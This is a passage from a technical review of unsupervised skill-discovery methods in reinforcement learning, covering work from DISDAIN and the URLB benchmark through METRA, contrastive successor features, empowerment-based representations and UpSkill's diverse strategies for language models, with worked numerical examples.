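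The agent's early behaviour therefore no longer determines which states the skills should cover. The agent explored a small square maze by itself using State Marginal Matching, which rewards it for visiting states it has seldom visited. The new skills spread over the whole maze, while the standard methods never reached the right-hand side. In the corridor, the skills were much the same from either starting point.

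In the maze with narrow gaps, however, the exploring agent failed too, and Campos and colleagues had to supply the states themselves. In the learning stage, an agent could also get stuck against a wall with its goal just behind it, because the reward depended on straight-line distance to the centre of a region. The researchers needed a separate technique to free it. Their results show that an agent can learn skills that cover a difficult maze once someone supplies the states, but not how it could find those states alone.

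### Rewarding disagreement between discriminators

A discriminator can be unsure which skill produced a state for two reasons. Several skills may lead to the same state, in which case the agent should change its behaviour, or the discriminator may have rarely seen the state, in which case the agent only needs to return there and provide more examples. The ordinary reward is low in both cases, which discourages the agent from visiting unfamiliar states. Strouse, Baumli and colleagues (2021), in *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration*, called this "pessimistic exploration" and proposed rewarding the agent for the second kind of uncertainty.

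They trained several discriminators on the same experience from different random starting weights. Where data are plentiful the discriminators come to agree, and in unfamiliar states they often do not. The bonus, which Strouse and colleagues named DISDAIN, is

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction).

For example, suppose there are two skills and two discriminators, and the agent is using skill 1. The program calculates the ordinary reward from the average of the discriminators' predictions.

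| First discriminator's probability for skill 1 | Second discriminator's probability for skill 1 | Ordinary reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.588 | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.368 |

In the second row, the skills overlap and the agent gets nothing. In the third row, the average prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 0.693, but each discriminator is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.325. The difference between the two entropies is the bonus, which the program multiplies by an adjustable weight and adds to the ordinary reward.

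Strouse and colleagues first tested their disagreement bonus, DISDAIN, on a grid of four rooms with 104 cells. The agent started in a corner, could reach 103 of the cells within its 20 steps, and had 128 skill labels. Without a bonus, it never learned more than the equivalent of 30 distinguishable skills and barely left the first room. With DISDAIN, it visited all four rooms and learned about three times as many skills, up to about 90 in the best runs. These figures come from the best ten of 20 runs for each method. Using two discriminators without rewarding their disagreement helped only slightly. A simple bonus of 1/√n for the nth visit to a final cell worked about as well as DISDAIN, so these results don't show that disagreement is a better signal than novelty.

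The 57 Atari games provide better evidence for that. Visit counts are impractical there because the agent sees images, which hardly ever repeat. Strouse and colleagues compared DISDAIN with a common substitute for counts, random network distillation, which rewards the agent more where it is bad at predicting the output of a fixed random network. Of the two, only DISDAIN increased the number of skills across the games. The DISDAIN agents also visited more states and tended to score more points when they switched between skills at random.

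The four-room result depends on the agent having enough labels to keep increasing its reward. An agent with 30 distinguishable skills gets a reward of ln 30 = 3.40 nats, and one with 90 gets ln 90 = 4.50. With 128 labels and a limited number of cells in the first room, the agent could raise its reward only by going through the doors. An ant with four labels already gets the maximum reward if its skills move it ten centimetres in distinguishable ways. The bonus might lead it to travel further for a while, but the bonus fades once the discriminators agree, and the ordinary reward is no higher for longer movements.

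*Learning to Discover Skills through Guidance* (2023) identifies another problem with a bonus that runs out. The first skills to reach a new area use up the bonus there, so little is left to attract skills still near the start.

Li, Blaes and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Skill Control via Self-supervised Adversarial Imitation of Unlabeled Mixed Motions*, used DISDAIN to train skills for a small four-legged robot, but also rewarded the robot for resembling recorded motions such as trotting and leaping. The recordings defined which kinds of movement were worthwhile, so the skill reward only had to make the movements distinguishable from one another.

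### Skill discovery in a common benchmark

Until 2021, researchers had tested these methods on different tasks, with different learning algorithms. *URLB* (Laskin, Yarats and colleagues, 2021) introduced a common benchmark, the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark. Its three simulated bodies are a two-legged walker confined to a vertical plane, a four-legged robot, and a jointed arm with a three-fingered gripper. An agent practises with one body for up to two million steps without any task. It then gets 100,000 steps to learn one of four tasks for that body, such as running, jumping or reaching a particular spot.

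Laskin and colleagues ran eight methods with the same underlying learning algorithm and repeated every test ten times. They sorted the methods into three groups:

- Knowledge-based methods reward an agent for prediction errors, or for disagreement between several predictive models.
- Data-based methods reward it for visiting a wide variety of states.
- Competence-based methods reward it for skills that have high mutual information with the states they visit, a narrower meaning than Oudeyer and Kaplan gave the term. This group consisted of DIAYN, a version of State Marginal Matching with skills, and APS, which combines a reward for varied states with one for recognisable skills.

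They measured each result against the score of an agent that had trained on the task itself for two million steps. The best methods reached 40 to 70% of that score. The competence-based group did worst overall, and none of its methods had the best average on any task. The gap was large on the arm, as the raw scores for three arm tasks show. The agents observed positions and joint angles directly, and all except those in the first column had practised for two million steps.

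| Target for the arm | No practice | Best knowledge- or data-based method | APS | State Marginal Matching | DIAYN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom right | 117 | 122 | 93 | 50 | 31 |
| Top left | 116 | 124 | 65 | 50 | 11 |
| Top right | 94 | 140 | 81 | 37 | 19 |

DIAYN agents did much worse on these tasks than agents that had never practised. Practice had given them habits that they had to unlearn, or at least could not use in the time available. In 9 of 18 comparisons across all three groups, longer practice brought no improvement or made the results worse. After only 100,000 steps of practice, APS had led on all four tasks for the four-legged robot, scoring 664 for walking when the next best method scored 265.

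Laskin and colleagues suspected that the competence-based methods had too few skills. DIAYN had 16 skill labels in these tests, and the benchmark's episodes continue after a fall. A fallen body can lie in many ways, so the easiest skills to tell apart are probably different ways of lying on the ground. The static poses that Božić and colleagues found in their half-cheetah fit this explanation.

In *CIC*, Laskin, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a one-legged hopper both with episodes that ended when it fell and with episodes of fixed length. When falling ended the episode, DIAYN scored higher than a curiosity method, but an agent that received a reward of 1 at every step scored higher than either. With fixed-length episodes, both DIAYN and the constant reward scored almost nothing, while the curiosity method still made some progress. The benchmark score measures only forward hopping, so the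 DIAYN hopper may have learned other skills. But the result supports the earlier suspicion that it learned to balance because falling ended the episode.

By September 2022, *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (2022) reported nearly optimal scores on the benchmark for agents that saw only images and learned a model of their environment. The paper also notes as a limitation that practice and test take place in almost the same environment. That makes it easier for such agents to learn beforehand how the environment works.

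### Contrastive intrinsic control

*CIC* argues that the mutual-information objective was sound but that earlier methods had approximated it badly. Most of them used the form H(Z) − H(Z | S) and kept the first term high by drawing labels Z evenly. This guarantees varied labels, but a few labels can be easy to recognise even if the agent's behaviour varies very little. Laskin and colleagues therefore used the other form, H(T) − H(T | Z), where T is a transition from one state to the next, so that maximising the first term directly encourages varied behaviour.

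Their method, contrastive intrinsic control, estimates this variety from distances. A network turns each transition into a summary h, and the program finds the most similar summaries h₁, …, h_k among other recorded transitions. The reward is proportional to

(1/k) Σ ln ‖h − hᵢ‖.

Doubling all these distances adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the sum's average, and the number of labels does not limit this average. But the distances are between learned summaries, not places, so doubling them does not necessarily double the physical distance in metres.

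The summaries come from contrastive learning. Given a skill and a batch of transitions, the network has to pick out the transition that the skill produced. This allowed Laskin and colleagues to use much richer labels of 64 numbers each. With fewer than ten numbers, the method seemed to do no better than earlier ones such as DIAYN.

On the benchmark's 12 tasks, contrastive intrinsic control scored 79% higher than APS, the best earlier competence-based method, and 18% higher than ProtoRL, the best of the other methods. The scores are averages that exclude the top and bottom quarters of the runs. An earlier conference submission of the same work, *CIC* (2022), reported gains of 91% and 26%.

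Laskin and colleagues compared four versions of the reward, all of which included the entropy term, on the eight tasks for the walker and the four-legged robot. Scores are fractions of an expert's score, averaged over three runs per task.

| Added to the entropy reward | Walker | Four-legged robot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Uncertainty of the discriminator | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
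| Similarity between skill and transition | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| The discriminator's own score | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.62 |

The last row is closest to mutual information, and it did worst, entirely because of the results on the four-legged robot. Laskin and colleagues therefore used only the entropy reward in the final method, so the agent gets no reward for making its skills distinguishable.

The ant example shows how this changes the objective. Suppose each of the ant's four skills follows a straight path and spends equal time in every centimetre of it, ignoring the shared starting point.

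| | Paths of 10 cm | Paths of 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of states over all skills | ln 40 = 3.69 | ln 4,000 = 8.29 |
| Variety of states within one skill | ln 10 = 2.30 | ln 1,000 = 6.91 |
| Mutual information | 1.39 | 1.39 |

The longer paths increase both lines by 4.61 nats, so their difference, the mutual information, stays the same. Without the second line, the ant gets more reward for walking farther. The final reward leaves out that half of the objective, so the improved scores are weak evidence that the original objective was sound.

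The contrastive part still mattered. When Laskin and colleagues used only the entropy reward, the four-legged robot failed to learn to stand during practice. It also failed with the contrastive part alone. Their explanation is that contrastive learning uses information about skills to group similar behaviours, so the entropy reward pushes the agent towards behaviours that really differ.

The earlier submission combined both parts in the reward for the two walking bodies but used no entropy term for the arm. The arm is fixed to a table and cannot fall, so even random movements are fairly useful. An agent may therefore need the entropy term more when its body easily stops moving.

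### What perfect optimisation would achieve

All these methods approximate the objective, so it is hard to tell from experiments what the objective itself favours. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine worked this out in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) for an agent that could perfectly maximise the mutual information between skills and states, including by choosing the skill prior.

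They described each policy by the share of time it spends in each state, written ρ(s), with earlier steps counting for more. In a world with three states, these shares are three numbers that add up to 1, so every policy is a point in a triangle. The agent usually cannot reach every point in the triangle. But if it can reach two points, it can reach every point on the line between them, for instance by tossing a weighted coin to decide which policy to follow. The reachable points therefore form a solid shape with flat sides and corners.

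A policy's average reward is Σ ρ(s) r(s), where r(s) is the reward for being in state s. This is a weighted sum of the shares, so some corner always achieves the highest value. Conversely, every corner is the best choice for some reward. A set of skills that included every corner would therefore contain an optimal policy for any reward that depends only on the state.

Mutual information can be written as the average distance between each skill and the average of all the skills:

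I(S; Z) = Σ p(z) D(ρ(· | z) ‖ ρ), where D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) ln [p(s)/q(s)].

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. To maximise the average divergence, the agent should use only skills that are as far as possible from the average distribution. Eysenbach and colleagues proved that these skills all lie at corners and are equally far from the average distribution. So every skill is optimal for some reward, but some corners may have no skill.

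For example, suppose an agent has three buttons in a room with three lamps, exactly one of which is lit. Each button sets the probabilities for which lamp lights next, regardless of which is lit now. Ignoring the lamp lit at the start, every policy produces a mixture of the three rows below, so the achievable distributions form a triangle with the rows as its corners.

| Button pressed at every step | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | Lamp 3 | Distance from the average of the first two rows |
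|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 0.310 |
| Button 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 0.310 |
| Button 3 | 35% | 35% | 30% | 0.154 |

An agent that maximises mutual information learns two skills, always pressing button 1 and always pressing button 2, and uses them equally often. Averaged over both skills, lamps 1, 2 and 3 light 45%, 45% and 10% of the time, and the mutual information is 0.310 nats. Always pressing button 3 produces lamp frequencies too close to this average to be worth including. If the agent pressed button 3 throughout a tenth of its episodes, the mutual information would fall to 0.292 nats. But if someone later offers a reward for lighting lamp 3, always pressing button 3 is the best policy by far, and neither skill uses that button.

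The gap can grow much wider in larger worlds. The agent learns at most as many different skills as there are states, except in special cases where many corners are equally far from the average. The number of corners can reach the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With ten states and four actions, there can be over a million corners but at most ten skills, and extra labels would only produce duplicates. Eysenbach and colleagues also tried counting actions as part of the outcome, but in an example with six corners, the agent still found three.

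Although the skills can miss the best policy, their average has a precise advantage as a starting point. Suppose the agent starts with the state shares ρ and then learns of a reward r. It moves to new shares ρ*, and its total loss is

(best possible average reward − average reward under ρ*) + D(ρ* ‖ ρ).

The loss has two parts, the reward the agent still misses and a penalty for moving away from its starting point ρ. Suppose an opponent chooses the reward that makes this loss as large as possible. For any corner ρ⁺, the opponent can choose r(s) = ln [ρ⁺(s)/ρ(s)], and the agent then does best to move all the way to ρ⁺, with a penalty of D(ρ⁺ ‖ ρ). The safest start is therefore the point whose distance to the furthest corner is smallest. By a known result in information theory, this point is the average of the skills that maximise mutual information.

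In the lamp example, starting from the average of the two skills limits the loss to 0.310 for any reward. Starting by pressing all three buttons equally often would put the agent closer to button 3, but would raise its distance to buttons 1 and 2 to 0.328. The start with the smallest worst-case loss lights lamp 3 only 10% of the time, the minimum for any policy. It is not necessarily the best start for a typical reward.

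The guarantee also assumes that the learner can move to the new state shares in one exact step, without having to learn how a change in its policy would affect where it spends its time. Eysenbach and colleagues describe this as a somewhat unrealistic model of how agents learn a task. The guarantee applies to an agent that picks one of its skills at random and runs it, whereas researchers usually look for the single skill that scores best.

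The distance in this theory depends only on the states' probabilities, not on where they are. For the ant, a spot ten metres away is no further from the average than one ten centimetres away if each belongs to only one skill. An ideal agent with a label for every spot where it could stay would cover them all, but with four labels it has no reason to prefer the distant ones. Other researchers responded by building a measure of distance into the objective.

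## New objectives that make skills travel further, 2022 to 2026

In 2022 Seohong Park and colleagues introduced Lipschitz-constrained Skill Discovery (LSD), in which an ant that walks ten metres can earn a hundred times as much as one that walks ten centimetres. The skill label z is a direction, written as a list of numbers, and a network φ turns each state into a point in a space with the same number of dimensions. For a step from s to s′, the reward is

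(φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

where the dot is the inner product, which measures how far the point has moved in the direction z. Without some limit, the network could simply magnify a twitch into a huge movement of φ. LSD therefore never lets two points be further apart than the states they represent:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖.

Without discounting, the rewards over an episode add up to (φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)) · z, where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last, because the intermediate terms cancel. Suppose φ is the ant's position in metres and the label points north. The ant earns 10 for walking ten metres north, 5 for walking the same distance 60 degrees off course, and −10 for walking it south. An ant that went north whatever its label would average zero, because the labels point in all directions equally often. The skills still have to differ, but the entropy of the label no longer limits the reward.

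### Making hard movements count for more

LSD measures distance between states, which are lists of numbers, and treats all the numbers alike. In a simulated task where a robot arm can push an object across a table, the arm can cover a large distance just by waving its gripper, so it has no particular reason to touch the object. Park, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, found that agents trained with LSD or DIAYN ignored the object. Earlier researchers had often dealt with such problems by telling the agent which parts of the state to attend to.

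Park and colleagues changed the distance instead. Their method, CSD, learns a model of how the state usually changes from one step to the next under the agent's current skills, and a change counts as large if the model finds it unlikely. When the parts of the state vary independently, the distance is a sum with one term for each part:

(actual change − expected change)² / variance.

Suppose the gripper typically moves about 5 cm per step and the object about 0.5 cm, with an expected change of zero for both. A 2 cm movement of the gripper counts as (2/5)² = 0.16, while the same movement of the object counts as (2/0.5)² = 16, so the agent can get far more reward by pushing the object. Once it pushes the object often enough that 4 cm is a typical movement, a 2 cm movement of the object counts as only (2/4)² = 0.25.

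As in the 2004 playroom experiment, the reward for an effect shrinks as the agent gets used to producing it. Park and colleagues were inspired by how people move on to harder skills after mastering easy ones. But CSD uses rarity as a stand-in for difficulty, so an easy movement that the agent has rarely made also counts as hard, and the agent gets no reward for improvement itself.

In the pushing task, CSD learned to move the object in many directions without being told to attend to it. Park and colleagues tested CSD in six manipulation and locomotion environments and report that it clearly outperformed earlier skill-discovery methods.

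### METRA and the number of steps between states

Neither kind of distance is much use if the agent sees only images. A moving shadow may change thousands of pixels, while a robot moving a little further down a long corridor may change very few. *METRA* (Park, Rybkin and Levine, 2023) therefore measures the distance between two states by the smallest number of steps the agent needs to get from one to the other, which depends on how the world works and not on how the agent sees it.

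METRA starts from the Wasserstein dependency measure. Mutual information compares how often states and skill labels occur together with how often they would if the labels were shuffled. METRA makes the same comparison using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. This distance depends on how far apart the states are, so skills that end ten metres apart score higher than skills that end ten centimetres apart.

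To compute this quantity, one can look for a function f(s, z) that gives high scores to real pairs of states and labels and low scores to shuffled pairs, without changing faster than the distance allows. Park and colleagues chose f(s, z) = φ(s) · z and, like variational intrinsic control, considered only the final state. If the labels average to zero, the shuffled pairs contribute nothing. Splitting what remains into single steps gives the same reward as in LSD, (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z, with a new constraint:

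‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ ≤ 1 whenever the agent can get from s to s′ in one step.

Two states 50 steps apart can then be at most 50 apart in φ. In training, the program repeats three operations:

1. The agent draws a label, acts under it for an episode and stores what happened.
2. The program adjusts φ to increase the reward on stored steps, with a penalty for steps longer than 1. It raises the weight of the penalty if φ breaks the limit and lowers it if φ keeps well within it.
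3. Soft actor-critic, the learning algorithm DIAYN used, adjusts the policy to earn more of the reward.

For the ant, φ had only two dimensions, so it could represent only a small part of the ant's 29-number state. Suppose a leg can swing through its full range in ten steps, while crossing the floor takes 200. Leg positions can then be at most 10 apart in φ, but opposite sides of the floor can be 200 apart, so the two dimensions are better used to represent where the ant is. Eysenbach and colleagues had to restrict DIAYN's discriminator to the ant's position by hand, whereas METRA learns to represent position without that restriction, provided that position is what takes longest to change.

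Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five environments. An ant and a half-cheetah observed their states directly. A four-legged robot, a humanoid and a robot arm in a kitchen had only 64-by-64-pixel images. Episodes did not end early when an agent fell. The researchers did not tell the agents which parts of the state were important, but they did colour the floor so that the walking robots could locate themselves from the images.

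METRA had the best coverage in most of these environments and was the only method that learned to move the four-legged robot and the humanoid around from images. DIAYN, DADS and contrastive intrinsic control left large parts of the space unexplored. Methods designed purely for exploration also failed to cover the floor with the ant, even though they had direct access to its state. Park and colleagues explain that joint angles can be combined in practically endless ways, so an agent that looks for new combinations can keep finding them without going anywhere. For the moving bodies, coverage meant how much ground they reached, a measure that suits METRA but would give a low score to a method that learned a hundred useful postures.

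When a second policy learned to choose among its skills, METRA did best or nearly best on five tasks. An agent can also head for a goal g without more training by using the direction from φ(s) to φ(g) as its skill label. On five goal-reaching tasks, this beat LEXA, which trains an agent specifically to reach goals.

Park and colleagues point out that distance in φ is the same in both directions. If stepping off a ledge takes one step and climbing back takes 200, the two states can be at most 1 apart in φ. They also note that each label can only reward movement in a straight line through φ. A lap of a running track therefore earns no net reward, however fast the agent runs.

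### How much of METRA is still mutual information

METRA's success seemed to show that mutual information was the wrong objective. Zheng, Tuyls and colleagues (2024), in *Can a MISL Fly?*, a paper published at the ICLR conference in 2025, replied that most of METRA could be explained without giving it up. (MISL stands for mutual information skill learning.)

Zheng and colleagues first observed that METRA's constraint limits the squared length of a step only on average, because it uses one penalty weight for all steps. They proved that this average is exactly 1 with the best φ, and they measured 0.9884 after long training with an ant. Individual steps varied around that value and some were longer than 1, so the distance between two states in φ can exceed the number of steps between them.

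They then compared METRA's loss for φ with a known lower bound on the mutual information between skills and transitions. If v = φ(s′) − φ(s) is the movement in φ, the bound is

I(S, S′; Z) ≥ E[v · z] − E[ln E_{z′} e^(v · z′)],

where z is the label the agent was using and z′ is a label drawn at random. The first term rewards movements that match the right label. The second is a penalty for movements that also match other labels. This is a contrastive bound, related to the loss in contrastive intrinsic control.

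METRA's loss has the same first term. Its penalty on long steps looks different, but Zheng and colleagues showed that it approximates the second. If labels are unit vectors in d dimensions, drawn evenly from all directions, then for small movements

ln E_{z′} e^(v · z′) ≈ ‖v‖² / (2d).

In two dimensions, the exact formula gives a movement of length 1 a penalty of 0.236, and the approximation gives 0.25. For a movement of length 2, they give 0.82 and 1. So METRA learns φ in nearly the same way as an agent that estimates mutual information.

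METRA drops the second term from the policy's reward. Earlier methods had generally used the same objective for the discriminator and the policy. The following table shows how dropping the term changes the reward for a single step with two-dimensional labels.

| Length of the movement in φ | Angle between movement and label | Reward without the second term | Reward with the second term |
|---|---|---|---|
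| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0° | 2.00 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 60° | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 60° | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Without the second term, a longer movement in even roughly the right direction always gets more reward. With it, an agent that is 60 degrees off course gets more reward for a shorter step. An agent that has just begun to learn is usually off course, so the full objective can teach it to keep its movements small. Zheng and colleagues call the omitted term "anti-exploration". They also prove that METRA's policy reward is a lower bound on the difference between the information that transitions carry about the skill and the information that φ's movement carries about the transition.

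Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to design a simpler method, contrastive successor features. It trains φ directly on the contrastive bound, so it does not need METRA's adjustable penalty weight. They multiplied the bound's second term by five, which made the bound looser but worked better. The policy gets the same reward as in METRA. For each action, the agent predicts a list of numbers, the total future movement in φ, rather than a single number for total future reward. The inner product of these predictions, called successor features, with z gives the value of the action for the current skill.

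They tested the method on six tasks, the five environments from METRA and another with a robot arm, and repeated each test ten times. It performed about as well as METRA, better on some tasks and worse on others, and in most settings both did better than the older methods. On the humanoid, the two explored equally well, but METRA was slightly better at reaching goals.

Three further experiments, all with the ant, tested which components mattered:

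- Replacing METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound made no difference to coverage.
- Putting the second term back into the policy's reward, so that the agent maximised mutual information alone, stopped contrastive successor features from discovering skills.
- Replacing the inner product (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z with other ways of scoring a match between a transition and a label ruined performance.

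This seems to settle part of the dispute. Mutual information still explains how these agents learn φ, without any need for Wasserstein distances. But mutual information alone did not train good skills. Zheng and colleagues conclude that maximising mutual information can still be effective, but this is true of their method only if one ignores the half of the bound they removed from the reward. Contrastive intrinsic control had also worked best without the part of its reward that made skills distinguishable. The decisive experiment used only one simulated body, though, and it would be good to repeat it on others.

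### What the learned features correspond to

An agent could in principle learn a φ that serves its reward but has little to do with the real layout of its world. In *Skill Learning via Policy Diversity Yields Identifiable Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026), Reizinger, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025) gave conditions under which this cannot happen. They imagine a robot that explores a maze using only a camera, and ask whether its features would contain its position and orientation.

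Contrastive successor features provably recover the true state up to a linear map, φ(o) = A s, where o is the agent's observation, s is the true state and A is a fixed matrix. If the true state is a position (x, y) in a maze, the network might learn (2x + y, x − y). A single matrix converts between the two sets of coordinates everywhere in the maze.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The labels cover every dimension of the state, and φ has as many dimensions as the state.
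- Every step changes the true state by the same amount. Under each skill the changes cluster around that skill's direction in a particular bell-shaped pattern, and over all skills they are spread evenly in all directions.
- The skills are already diverse, in the sense that an ideal observer could infer the skill from a single transition.
- The observations lose no information about the state, and training finds the best possible φ.

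The third is a strong assumption, because getting diverse skills is the hard part. The proof shows what an agent with such skills would learn about its world, but not whether training produces them. Reizinger and colleagues rely on measurements by Zheng and colleagues for the bell-shaped pattern and the even spread. But those measurements describe changes in φ, in an ant trained with METRA, while the assumption is about changes in the true state.

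They also proved that an agent acting completely at random cannot have diverse skills, since its actions would not depend on the label. They are therefore wary of rewarding randomness. But DIAYN gave random action only a small weight, and the proof does not cover that case.

Reizinger and colleagues fitted the best linear map between φ and the simulator's true state and measured how much of the variation it explained. The fit was strong for a half-cheetah, an ant and a four-legged robot that observed their states directly. When the four-legged robot saw only images, the fit was still good for the features but only moderate for their changes from step to step. A small, fixed set of labels worsened both the fit and the coverage, as the theory predicts.

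They also varied the number of dimensions of φ for the ant. When φ had fewer dimensions than the state, it could no longer represent the state linearly, but the skills still transferred well to new tasks. METRA's φ for the ant had only two dimensions, far fewer than the proof requires. An agent can therefore learn skills that transfer without recovering the whole state.

### Perceiving what matters for control

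Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach (2026), in *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control*, asked which differences between states agents learn to notice when they maximise empowerment. They distinguished a forward representation, which describes what the agent can bring about from a state, from a backward representation, which describes how the agent could have reached that state.

Bastankhah and colleagues give the example of a door that is open half the time. An agent standing next to it got there in the same way whether the door is open or locked, so the backward representation is the same. The forward representations differ because an open door gives the agent more control over what happens next. METRA and contrastive successor features use the same representation, φ, for both ends of a transition. In a small constructed world, they found that forcing the forward and backward representations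 to agree reduced the measured empowerment from 0.69 nats to 0.

They also divided the world into things the agent controls, things outside its control that affect them, and everything else. For a pedestrian, these might be her own position, the traffic and the falling leaves. They proved that at least one optimal set of skills ignores the leaves. If the agent also keeps its representations and policies as simple as possible, its features ignore the leaves too. In theory, the same objective can therefore make an agent ignore the leaves and still attend to the traffic, a combination that *Variational Intrinsic Control* had not tested.

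However, Bastankhah and colleagues gave examples in which even both kinds of representation together miss something relevant to control. They ruled this out for worlds in which the relevant part has no randomness and any two outcomes can be reached from some common starting point in the same number of steps.

In the experiments, METRA agents in maze, ant and kitchen environments received observations with added random numbers that changed gradually and had no effect on anything. The learned features varied at least about 1,000 times more with the relevant parts of the observation than with this noise. Agents that used these features to learn a task did much better than agents that used the noisy observations directly.

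This is good evidence that METRA agents can filter out noise, but weaker evidence for the theory, which is about agents that maximise mutual information exactly. Bastankhah and colleagues justify using METRA on the grounds that it is equivalent to a mutual-information objective, citing Zheng and colleagues, but that equivalence is approximate and holds only for the way METRA learns φ.

### People choosing which skills count

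Distance is a rough guide to which skills are worth having, and it becomes less helpful as bodies get more complicated. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* reports tests on a simulated humanoid that needs 69 numbers to specify each action. When trained with METRA, the humanoid moved its arms, legs, torso and head independently and apparently at random. DIAYN did not produce meaningful behaviour either.

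The method in that paper uses one reward for both imitation and discovery. It started from 20 recorded human motions, including walking, running, sidestepping and punching, each with its own direction as a skill label. The humanoid also practised with random directions as labels, which taught it variations that nobody had recorded. For example, it learned to sidestep while turning by different amounts from a single recording of a sidestep to the right. When it had to reach a goal in front of it while moving backwards, it took a long detour to avoid turning round.

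This method uses DIAYN's reward rather than METRA's. After a full stride, a humanoid is back in the same pose, measured relative to its own body, so the net movement in φ is zero and METRA gives no reward for the stride. Adding the humanoid's location to its state did not help, because φ then represented little else. DIAYN does not reward larger differences between skills more than smaller ones, but this matters less if people have already chosen the differences.

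In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*, Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) have people label short clips of the agent's behaviour during training. Each label either names the kind of behaviour, such as running or jumping, or marks it as irrelevant. A network learns to predict these labels. The agent then gets a reward when its behaviour looks like the kind assigned to its current skill, on top of rewards for variety and distinguishability similar to those in contrastive intrinsic control.

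The usual alternative is to show people two clips and ask which they prefer. Hussonnois and colleagues argue that this becomes inefficient when there are many kinds of worthwhile behaviour. By their analysis, the chance that a comparison tells the agent something about a relevant kind falls in proportion to the number of kinds, while the chance for naming stays about the same. In a simple navigation task with up to 16 target areas, agents trained on comparisons missed more and more of the areas, while agents trained on names kept covering them.

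With 1,400 labels, the method generally beat its competitors on four simulated bodies after further training on each task. Its advantage over a comparison-based method was less clear before that training. Nearly all the labels came from a program that used the test tasks' reward functions, so the agents received information about the test while practising. In the one trial with real people, the researchers themselves gave 400 labels for the navigation task in about 20 minutes, and these differed from the program's labels 30% of the time.

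When the program in this work picked clips at random from the hopper's practice, only 2% showed a relevant kind of behaviour. Achiam and colleagues had suspected much the same of their simulated toddler. Both of the newer methods rely on people to judge which skills are worth having, and the reward for diversity produces variations on those skills.

### Different answers from a language model

*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied skill discovery to language models. Developers often train these models on problems with checkable answers and reward correct ones. This tends to make a model's repeated answers more alike, which is a drawback when it has several attempts and needs only one to succeed. The usual measure of success in this setting is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt has a 40% chance of success, pass@5 is 1 − 0.6⁵ ≈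 92% when the attempts are independent, but only 40% when all five are identical.

In UpSkill, the skill label is a strategy number from 1 to 5, which the program puts in front of the problem. Nobody says what the strategies should be. The model gets the usual reward for a correct answer and an additional one for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes:

ln [ probability of the token under the strategy in use / average probability under all five strategies ].

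If a token has a probability of 0.6 under strategy 2 and 0.1 under each of the others, its average probability is 0.2. Its reward under strategy 2 is therefore ln(0.6/0.2) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. At test time the model answers once under each strategy.

Shah and colleagues present the sum of these rewards as an estimate of the mutual information between strategy and answer. That mutual information cannot exceed ln 5 = 1.61 nats for a whole answer, but their reward can reach 1.61 for every token, because its baseline is always an equal mixture of the five strategies, even when earlier tokens have already revealed the strategy. The reward therefore encourages the model to keep the strategies distinct throughout the answer, much as METRA's reward encourages its ant to keep walking.

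They also derived a link between mutual information and pass@k. Suppose a model solves a problem half the time, so at least one of two independent attempts succeeds 75% of the time. If training splits the model into one strategy that always solves the problem and another that never does, the average is still 50%, but trying each strategy once always produces a solution. Their proof assumes that the strategies average out to the original model and that strategies which differ more in their answers also differ more in their chances of success. They acknowledge that the first assumption is hard to enforce.

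In the first test, a small model had to combine single-digit numbers into a correct sum or similar expression. With only the reward for correctness, it settled on one approach and scored 79% with either one attempt or five. With the added reward, its strategies came to differ in which arithmetic operations they used most. Its score rose to 90% with five attempts but fell to 39% with one.

They then trained three small open models on 2,000 grade-school word problems and tested them on 500 others. The table shows how much this training changed pass@5 in the best configurations.

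| Model | Correctness reward only | Strategy reward only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | +3.8% | +5.2% | +7.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | +2.8% | +0.8% | +3.6% |

The strategy reward improved Qwen's score even without any information about which answers were correct, and the combined reward did not reduce single-attempt accuracy in either model. The gains are modest, and the researchers left out runs where training had gone wrong. The third model was a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen already trained to imitate the reasoning model R1. Its pass@5 rose by 5.2% with the correctness reward alone and fell by 9.8% with both rewards. Shah and colleagues suspect that its small size and heavy earlier training made it more sensitive to the new reward.

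Using more than five strategies did not help. The strategies learned on word problems also did not carry over to programming. On a standard coding test, models trained with the strategy reward did no better than those trained without it, and Llama did substantially worse than it had before any training.

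## Skill discovery, empowerment and keeping options open, 2021 to 2026

METRA's ant starts every episode where its designers put it and learns what it can do from there, but it gets no reward for finding a place from which it could do more. Klyubin and colleagues invented empowerment to score places by how much an agent could do from them. Researchers have often used the word for skill learning too, because the same mutual information appears in both. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues explain the difference with a hiker on a mountain. At the peak she has potential empowerment, because every trail is open to her. Effective empowerment is what she achieves by using her skills to walk down one of them. Capdepuy had already drawn this distinction in 2011.

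### Good skills and good places

Effective empowerment is the information that a particular set of skills achieves from a starting state s:

𝔈_eff(π, s) = I(Z; S₊ | s).

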